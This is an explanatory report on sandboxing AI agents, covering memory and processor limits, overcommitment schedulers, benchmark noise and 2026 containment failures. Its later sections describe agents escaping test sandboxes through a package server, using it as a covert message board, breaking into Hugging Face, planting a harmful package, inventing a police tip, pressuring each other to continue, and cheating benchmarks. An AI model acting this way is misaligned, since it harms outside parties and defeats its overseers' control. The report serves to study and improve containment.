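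Past runs are a poor predictor of the resources the next one will need. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks and was almost unrelated to the length of the agent's conversation. In three runs of one task, the agent took 222, 259 and 402 seconds and produced three different solutions. Agents also tend to rerun the same tests many times, and in the worst case, unreleased memory from earlier attempts grew to 502 MB. A memory limit that is high enough for the first attempt may therefore be too low for later ones.

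Memory use is easier to predict for the next command than for the whole task. *TenonAgent* describes a model that forecasts it from the command and what the agent has done so far. The model flagged 83% of the actions that went on to use more than 1 GB, and 77% of its warnings were correct. The forecasts are accurate enough for deciding when to start a command, but a hard limit based on them would still kill some legitimate work.

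### How many sandboxes fit in 128 GB

Suppose every sandbox on a machine with 128 GB of memory behaves like the medical-imaging task. If the operator reserves 4 GB for each, 32 sandboxes fit. Reserving only the average of 264 MB would fit more than 480, but leave little memory for bursts.

A simple model shows how much room the bursts need. Memory use in this task fell back to about 230 MB after the peak. If a sandbox is always either at 230 MB or at 4,060 MB, it has to be at the peak 0.9% of the time to average 264 MB:

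(264 − 230) / (4,060 − 230) = 0.009

If the bursts are independent, the chance that too many coincide follows from the number of sandboxes.

| Sandboxes | Memory between bursts | Bursts that fit at once | Chance at any moment that more coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 GB | 32 | None |
| 300 | 67 GB | 16 | Less than one in a million |
| 480 | 108 GB | 5 | About one in four |

On these assumptions, the operator could host about nine times as many sandboxes as with full reservations and almost never run out of memory. With 480 sandboxes, the machine would run short of memory about a quarter of the time.

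The assumption that bursts are independent is weak, because training systems start many attempts together and often give several agents the same task. In one of Amazon's training runs, Yan and colleagues counted 64 attempts that started within a second. If all 64 agents install the same packages at about the same time, their bursts will coincide, and 17 coinciding bursts are enough to exhaust the machine with 300 sandboxes. *TenonAgent* tested this case by submitting identical tasks together. Without memory controls, out-of-memory kills rose sharply.

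### A limit for each tool call

A single limit on a whole sandbox applies equally to listing changed files and running a full test suite. Zheng and colleagues built a system, also called AgentCgroup, that gives each shell command its own cgroup within the sandbox's cgroup. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects the command to use a little memory or a lot, and a wrapper around the shell turns this hint into a soft limit for that command.

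To avoid killing anything when memory runs short, code loaded into the kernel delays low-priority commands each time they request more memory, and freezes them if the delays don't help enough. This control runs in the kernel because an ordinary supervisor needs tens of milliseconds to notice a shortage and respond, and memory use in these runs could grow by 3 GB in a second.

If the kernel kills a command anyway, or slows it so much that it can't finish, the wrapper adds a message to the command's error output. The message gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller attempt. The model might then run one test file instead of the whole suite.

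An agent that says every command needs a lot of memory would get the most generous treatment each time, so the sandbox's overall limit must still apply.

Zheng and colleagues prefer freezing a container to killing it because killing it loses the agent's conversation, and preparing a new container took 31 to 48% of a task's total time. The conversation is lost in their setup because the harness runs inside the container. If the harness runs outside, as OpenAI recommends, the conversation is preserved and the harness can report the failure to the model.

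A small evaluation of AgentCgroup replayed the recorded memory use of three agents at 50 times the original speed. Together the agents needed about 1,233 MB, but the machine allowed them only 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the three. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority agent took 2.8% longer. In another test with 1,300 MB, the slowest 5% of the high-priority agent's memory requests took at least 71 milliseconds without AgentCgroup and at least 50 with it.

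These results show that slowing two agents can get a third through a shortage of about 11%, but not what happens with hundreds of agents or a much larger shortage. The replays had no live model to read the error messages, so the most original part of the design, feedback meant to lead the agent to choose an approach that uses fewer resources, remains untested. The prototype also needs changes to the Linux kernel that were still under review.

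### Overcommitting idle sandboxes

Agents leave much of a machine idle because they spend most of their time waiting for the model. In sampled traces from Amazon's Sandman, waiting took up 74 to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime. Huang and colleagues report that about 90% of the sandboxes on DeepSeek's DSec used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested.

An operator can use this idle capacity by overcommitting, which means admitting sandboxes whose combined limits exceed what the machine has. DSec does this by checking how busy a machine is rather than how much its sandboxes might use, and a machine that is already short of capacity rejects new sandboxes. Suppose each of the 3,200 containers that DSec has run on one machine had a memory limit of 4 GB, as in Huang and colleagues' sample request. The limits would total about 13 TB on a machine with roughly 1.6 TB of memory,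 which would run out if one container in eight used its full allowance.

Sandman doesn't overcommit its machines. Kubernetes reserves each sandbox's full limit, typically 2 processors and 8 GB of memory, for as long as the sandbox exists. One common type of machine has 96 processors, enough for 46 such sandboxes, but only enough memory for 21. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, Yan and colleagues found that programs used 10.5% of the processor capacity reserved for them and 1.9% of the memory.

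Amazon loses little by not overcommitting memory. Yan and colleagues put the cost of the sandboxes at 1.7 to 4.0% of the cost of the GPUs in the same training runs. Even if overcommitting halved the sandbox bill, it would save at most 2% of the GPU bill, and a memory shortage that disrupted training could easily cost more.

Operators who run agents on a cheap model have more reason to overcommit, because sandboxes make up a larger share of their costs. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal. Processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16% of the total with GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna. As models get cheaper and sandbox prices stay about the same, more operators will have a reason to overcommit.

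Memory is harder to share than processor time because a sandbox's programs and files stay in memory even while it waits. *TenonAgent* deletes waiting sandboxes and rebuilds them later. It also delays an action until the memory it is predicted to need is available. If the memory used by running commands still grows too quickly, it withholds processor time from some of them.

In one test on a virtual machine with 4 processors and 8 GB of memory, a batch of data-analysis tasks took 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent. It took 43.4 minutes without any control, largely because agents ran out of memory or time and had to start again. In other tests, TenonAgent had no failures even when the combined peaks of all tasks submitted in a ten-second burst reached 8.6 times the machine's memory, though many of those tasks were waiting their turn and did not run at the same time. Failures returned when the researchers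 made the reserve of free memory too small, because programs could use it up before the controller reacted.

### Contention changes what an agent measures

A shortage can do harm even if every program finishes with the right output. Suppose an agent is trying to make the sales program faster. The first version takes 40 seconds. The second is more efficient, but it takes 50 seconds because other sandboxes are busy when the agent tests it. The agent discards it and continues with the less efficient version.

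Li and colleagues use the term "tool-call fidelity" for how well a shared machine preserves the results and running times that a tool call would have on reserved resources. Their system, TideSand, is meant to overcommit a machine without losing fidelity. Its main idea is to delay tool calls before they start, because a delay then doesn't affect the measurement the way a slowdown during the call would.

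The agent sends its requests to the model through a proxy. If the model's reply contains a shell command, the proxy holds that part of the reply until the machine has enough free capacity. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow model. Replies that contain only file reads or edits don't have to wait for processors.

TideSand predicts how many processors a command will need from the highest use in the sandbox's last three demanding calls. If the prediction is at least half the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the whole limit, and otherwise it reserves roughly the predicted amount. It releases the command only if

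*U* + *P* + *r* ≤ 0.7*C*

where *U* is the number of processors in use, *P* is the expected use by recently released commands that the measurements don't show yet, *r* is the new reservation and *C* is the number of processors in the machine. The test machine made 56 processors available to sandboxes, so the limit was 39.2. If 30 are in use, 3 more are pending and a command reserves 8, the total is 41 and the command waits. A smaller command that reserves 3 can go ahead of it, because that total is only 36. TideSand applies a similar rule to memory traffic, the rate at which programs move data to and from memory.

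When memory use passes 90%, TideSand takes sandboxes that are waiting for the model and moves their data to disk. It starts loading the data back when the model's next tool call reaches the proxy. If it loaded the data only when the command needed it, the agent's measurement would include the loading time.

Predictions can still be wrong, so TideSand saves the state of some sandboxes before a call that could cause a spike. If the machine stays above 85% of its processor or memory-traffic capacity for three seconds, TideSand stops the calls with a saved state that most exceed their reservations, restores their sandboxes and reruns the calls later. In the tests, it saved the state before fewer than 3% of calls and rolled back fewer than 0.5%. A rollback can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email, so operators should exclude calls with such effects from this step.

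### Throughput and errors on AlgoTune

Li and colleagues recorded agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three benchmarks, then replayed the recordings under different policies. They counted a call as faithful if it took less than 10% longer than the slowest of five runs on reserved resources. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, with similar fidelity. At similar throughput, TideSand's fidelity was 7 to 44% higher than that of policies that overcommitted without controlling individual calls.

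The gain in throughput is partly due to the tasks' large reservations. Each sandbox for AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up numerical programs, reserves 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. Only seven of these sandboxes fit on the test machine at a time, although they are mostly idle. Tasks that reserve less would leave less unused capacity to recover.

AlgoTune also shows how contention affects scores. Li and colleagues rescored the same finished programs for 32 tasks under each policy.

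| Policy | Average change in score from strict reservation | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| A second run with strict reservation | +1% | 5% |
| Overcommitting without control of each call | +77% | 278% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |

The average error fell about 19-fold, from 77% to 4%. The spread fell by a similar factor, from 278% to 14%, which is better evidence because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. The programs were the same, so the higher average under overcommitment doesn't mean that they were better.

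Every agent in the replays repeated its recorded actions, so the replays couldn't show whether accurate timings would improve agents' decisions. They probably would for agents that choose between programs by speed, but for an agent that edits documents, it hardly matters whether a command takes one second or two.

### Delaying compared with slowing

Li and colleagues criticize AgentCgroup for slowing tool calls too much. In their tests, AgentCgroup had about the same throughput as overcommitting up to the machine's full capacity, and only 52 to 84% of its tool calls were faithful. TideSand's fidelity was higher on every benchmark.

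However, they tested their own adaptation of AgentCgroup, which controlled the whole sandbox instead of each command and used an ordinary control loop instead of code in the kernel. It also replaced the agent's response to feedback with a fixed rule that raised a command's priority after it had been slowed for 30 seconds. The comparison is therefore fair evidence about slowing running commands, but weaker evidence about AgentCgroup itself.

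*TenonAgent* also reports that, in the data-analysis test with 8 GB of memory, AgentCgroup took 293.4 minutes, 37 times as long as the TenonAgent system and nearly seven times as long as using no control. This is probably because a slowed or frozen program keeps its memory. If several programs hold part of what they need and none can get the rest, they can block one another for a long time. Making commands wait before they start avoids much of this, because a command that hasn't started holds no memory of its own.

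Delaying works best as the normal method, with slowing and freezing as a fallback when a running command uses more than expected. A harness also needs a long timeout for the model's replies, or it may treat a delayed reply as a lost connection. TideSand's delays don't restrain a hostile guest, which could use a harmless-looking call to leave a busy process running in the background, limited only by the sandbox's own caps.

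### When one guest harms another

Memory limits prevent a sandbox from causing a shortage for its neighbours only if the machine's memory isn't overcommitted. If it is, several sandboxes may together use more than the machine has without any of them exceeding its own limit. The kernel may then kill a process in a sandbox that did nothing unusual. An attacker who controls a few sandboxes could cause this deliberately by using the full allowance in all of them at once.

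Programs on the same machine can also slow each other down by sharing parts of the processor. Huang and colleagues ran a chess program that had to respond quickly alongside background work using half the machine's capacity. Each move took 45.2% longer than on an otherwise idle machine. Giving the chess program priority reduced its delay by at most 3.4%, because two programs can still run on the same physical core and compete for its circuits. When DSec also kept background work off the cores the chess program was using, the slowdown fell to 17.3%.

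Some accidents on DSec affected more than the agent that caused them. One agent ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform's recording of the output grew to tens of gigabytes. Another searched every file on the system, including a special kernel file that triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. A memory cap would not have prevented either accident. DSec limits the damage from such failures by separating users, so fewer sandboxes fit on each machine.

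Agents on different machines may still share the services that create sandboxes. At Amazon, two training runs that started together sent 132 creation requests in one second, when the average was 1.8. An evaluation that sent its requests without pacing disrupted other teams' jobs, even though each sandbox stayed within its limits. Yan and colleagues added pacing and expanded the overloaded service. However, each part of Sandman that creates sandboxes still has its own budget, so several jobs together can overload the service.

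### Limits that change test scores

Resource limits also affect what a benchmark measures. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement, and the rate of infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

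Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented accidental kills, and scores hardly changed because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they allowed new approaches. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large Python packages. Under a tight limit, the installation runs out of memory before these models write any of their solution, while a model that writes the calculation from scratch can succeed. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from economical models to those that use heavy tools.

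Six points is a large difference on a leaderboard, but chance can produce one of similar size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on another coding benchmark and found that a score based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used. Repeating a test averages out this variation but not the effect of a memory limit, which pushes the score in the same direction every time. Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than 3 points with skepticism unless the resource settings are known and match.

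When a safety test measures whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, an out-of-memory kill looks like a failed attempt, so the model appears less capable than it is. An attacker with a larger machine would not have the same limit.

In training, the same code can receive different rewards if it runs under inconsistent conditions. Yan and colleagues tested 500 known correct solutions under various conditions, and 15 got different verdicts. Eleven of these differed when outgoing traffic was blocked, so network rules probably mattered more than memory or processor limits. Before grading, Sandman now checks that the sandbox's network access, processor quota, memory limit and time limit match the declared settings.

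Anthropic's main advice is to set, for each task, a guaranteed amount of resources for the sandbox and a higher limit at which the kernel kills it. The gap absorbs short bursts, and the upper limit keeps a model from succeeding just by using more resources. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures to 2.1% without significantly changing scores. A machine that overcommits must still be able to supply the guaranteed amount, or the result will again depend on what else is running on it.

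Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which gives every task eight hours. Its maintainers now treat any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, and earlier results don't carry over until someone reruns the tests.

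## What sandboxes missed in practice

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that agents in their security tests had broken into other organizations' systems. The agents usually got out through a service or connection that somebody had left open, on purpose or by mistake. On DeepSeek's DSec platform, agents did damage with ordinary commands without leaving the platform.

### A package server that became a message board

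OpenAI's technical report describes tests of how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in separate containers and should have had no internet access. They sometimes needed to install packages, so OpenAI let the containers contact Artifactory, an internal package server with internet access. In July, agents used previously unknown flaws in that server to get online. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test tasks. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

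The agents' isolation from each other failed before their isolation from the internet. OpenAI had given them a shared login for the package server that also let them write files there. On May 12, during a training run, one agent left a note asking for a missing file. Others found it and left their own notes, and agents that should have worked alone began to exchange requests and discoveries without needing to exploit any flaw. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet through the server.

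OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | Monitoring software reported a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to the tests, recognized the message board and advised that the tests could continue |
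| July 4–5 | Heavy traffic from the agents made the package server unavailable | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew of; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Monitoring software reported unusual requests involving identities and permissions | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents with the break-in |

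The first containment came 54 days after the first note. Agents were online again on July 8, a day after the tests resumed, and OpenAI noticed 11 days later.

Resetting a sandbox, or a server next to it, can't undo what a model learned in training. The July repair erased the agents' notes, but OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the activity while the message board existed, and unauthorized communication became more common during that training. On July 8, agents running that model set up a new board on the rebuilt server.

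On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network rules blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package server, which the rules allowed as an exception.

After July 20, OpenAI removed the package server from this environment, required microVMs for all workloads there and at first blocked all their outgoing traffic. The company's main security lesson is that prevention, detection and mitigation each need several independent controls.

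### What a traffic cap would have changed

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, faults OpenAI's staff as well as its software. Green writes that an internal team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. OpenAI acted only on July 4 and 5, when the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI's own dates match this account. Responders had also found the message board by the June 27 alert, yet they let the tests continue.

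With a cap on each run's traffic to the package server, and an alert when a run reached it, the July investigation might have started up to a week earlier. Agents had administrator access to the server from June 26 and kept it busy until it failed on July 4. OpenAI would also have needed a limit on total traffic from all the tests, since many agents can each stay below their own limit and still overload a shared server.

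But people had already seen the June 27 alert and decided that nothing needed to stop. They might have responded to a second alert the same way. A cap that paused the run until somebody approved continuing it would have been more useful, because the agents would have been idle while the staff investigated.

A cap without an alert could have made things worse. The crash led OpenAI to examine the server closely, and if a cap had only slowed the agents down, the server might have stayed up for weeks longer.

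No reasonable traffic cap would have stopped the early activity, because a note asking for a file takes a few dozen bytes, while an ordinary package installation can transfer hundreds of megabytes. The kind of request, not the volume, triggered the July 19 alert. OpenAI could have set a similar alert for any sandbox that created a file or folder on the package server, since installing packages only requires read access.

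Limiting effort per task might have done more than limiting traffic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the main test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents that drove the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning and rarely gave up. A cap on model use per task would have ended many of those runs, but it would also have made the models look less capable in a test meant to find their upper limit. Giving agents an accepted way to report that they are stuck would probably have less of a downside.

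OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that the test would measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI reports that those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Anthropic also runs this kind of test without its usual safeguards, which makes containment more important.

### Connections that were open from the start

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. A misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the test environments had left an internet connection open.

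The problem went unnoticed for about three months, although finding it took only a day once somebody looked. That search missed a set of runs containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another incident of similar severity.

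A check at start-up, like the one in *Arctic-SWE*, could have caught the open connection before the first command.

The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Python's public package registry was the fastest to detect a problem. Its security systems removed a harmful package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but 15 real systems had already run it.

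The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately turned on internet access in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports the institute's conclusion that the model did not escape its sandbox and that no real-world harm resulted. Both accounts can be true, since an action can affect people without harming them. The sandbox enforced its rules, which allowed internet access. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

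Anthropic's report on unintended actions, published on October 9, covers milder cases. In tests and internal use, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the form was a police department's page for tips and that Claude had invented the tip. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. A transcript review that began in July uncovered most of the cases.

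Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. But as Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often Claude did this. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch this behavior. The tools blocked every case in the report, but that is a limited test because Anthropic already knew about those cases.

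Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the flagged tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI on June 27, by contrast, the agents kept working while people decided what to do.

### Ordinary commands on DSec

DSec agents crashed a kernel with a file search and produced tens of gigabytes of output without trying to escape the sandbox.

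In the first case, the weakness was the shared kernel. The search only read files, so the command would not have looked dangerous to a reviewer. In the second case, the platform's own software stored the output, so a limit on the agent's program might not have counted it. Huang and colleagues list damaged file systems, exhausted resources and interference with system components among their reasons for treating agents as untrustworthy. They analyze what an agent did and add access rules to block it. These rules prevent a repeat, but the next agent may find a different file that crashes the kernel. The virtual machine around DSec's containers protects better because it limits the damage from crashes that nobody predicted.

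People eventually notice a crash or a full disk. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents took much longer to discover, partly because they mostly didn't disrupt the companies' own systems.

DSec also depends on services outside the sandboxes. Its trusted training servers and its sandboxes are on separate networks, and the API server is the only permitted path between them. This is sensible, but it makes the API server an obvious target, as the package server was at OpenAI. Any storage that several sandboxes can write to is also an obvious target, because agents could leave notes there.

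### Closing an outside source of answers

An open connection can also ruin a measurement. OpenAI found that most of the agents involved already had the correct answer, which they had worked out by cheating with the benchmark's public code. They continued because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores. Any credit for the answers they already had would have rewarded them for searching the web instead of finding flaws in software.

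If an operator closes such a source, the scores of models that relied on it should fall. But scores can also fall without cheating, because network rules block packages and documentation that legitimate solutions need. Blocking outgoing traffic changed the verdict on about 2% of the known correct solutions that Amazon tested, so lost access alone could lower a score by about two points.

A fairer comparison would keep the packages available in both runs and block only the places that hold answers. The operator could then read the transcripts of tasks whose results changed to see whether the agent had used those places.

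Network rules can't fix weak tests inside the sandbox. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 coding tasks whose tests could distinguish the original bug from the official fix. In 5,351 (30%) of them, a plausible but wrong fix still earned full credit. When the researchers made weak tests stricter, the model they trained appeared to master fewer of its training tasks but did better on problems it had not trained on.

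### Is sandboxing enough?

Green asks whether sandboxing is enough to contain rogue agents. The best argument that it can be is that the sandboxes in the serious incidents were badly set up. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models, it found no run in which a model broke through the company's own sandbox tooling to reach outside it. Models did use some misconfigurations, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic's four serious incidents involved an open connection, and OpenAI's agents shared a writable server with a route to the internet. Alderson, who had warned in January about sandboxing agents, expected end users to configure sandboxes poorly but was surprised to see escapes at the leading labs, and suspects that they reflect how those companies think about security.

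Engineers could also build much stronger sandboxes. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard describes Guillotine, a hypervisor proposed by Mickens, Radway and Netravali for models that might go rogue. It would be cut off from outside networks, enforce isolation in hardware and have fail-safes modeled on those of nuclear power plants. Cutting off the network would have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face, but it would also prevent an agent from doing work such as answering email.

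Ordinary sandboxes give less reason for confidence. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says this approach won't work and quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to remove all doubt. The tester concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much code open to attack, and that even a display adds more. OpenAI's incident supports this view. Agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox and later of an underlying machine, so configuration alone doesn't explain the failures. But the tester's result covers standard products, so it doesn't show that a purpose-built system like Guillotine would fail.

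Text that agents are allowed to exchange is a harder problem for any sandbox. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to the next) as having two halves, a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another on the package server, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that personal agents could do the same through email, chat and shared documents. OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although Green knows of no such injections outside tests.

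OpenAI's account describes one agent influencing another. An agent paused after recognizing that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) proposes supplementing the sandbox, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, with authorization rules for what the agent may do there. Each permission should specify who the agent is acting for, the action, the resource and the conditions, and should never become broader when one agent delegates to another. DSec has a similar rule for managing its own platform, where agents can create subprojects and hand out part of their quota but can't grant permissions they don't have. Such limits might have kept the model within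 scope in the UK institute's tests, where the internet was open by design.

The model's own judgment is another possible layer of protection, and Anthropic came to give it more weight. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Later, eSecurity Planet reports, it also named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. One research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real, so good judgment can limit the damage after containment fails. But Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, so operators can't yet rely on that judgment.

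Sandboxing has the stronger case for tests that can run offline, provided the operator checks that the environment is closed and gives agents no shared place to write. Green's objection holds for an agent that handles email or edits shared documents, because the agent can do harm through the same access that makes it useful. Companies are giving agents more of that access. Anthropic writes that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to allow a year earlier. In its view, better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing.
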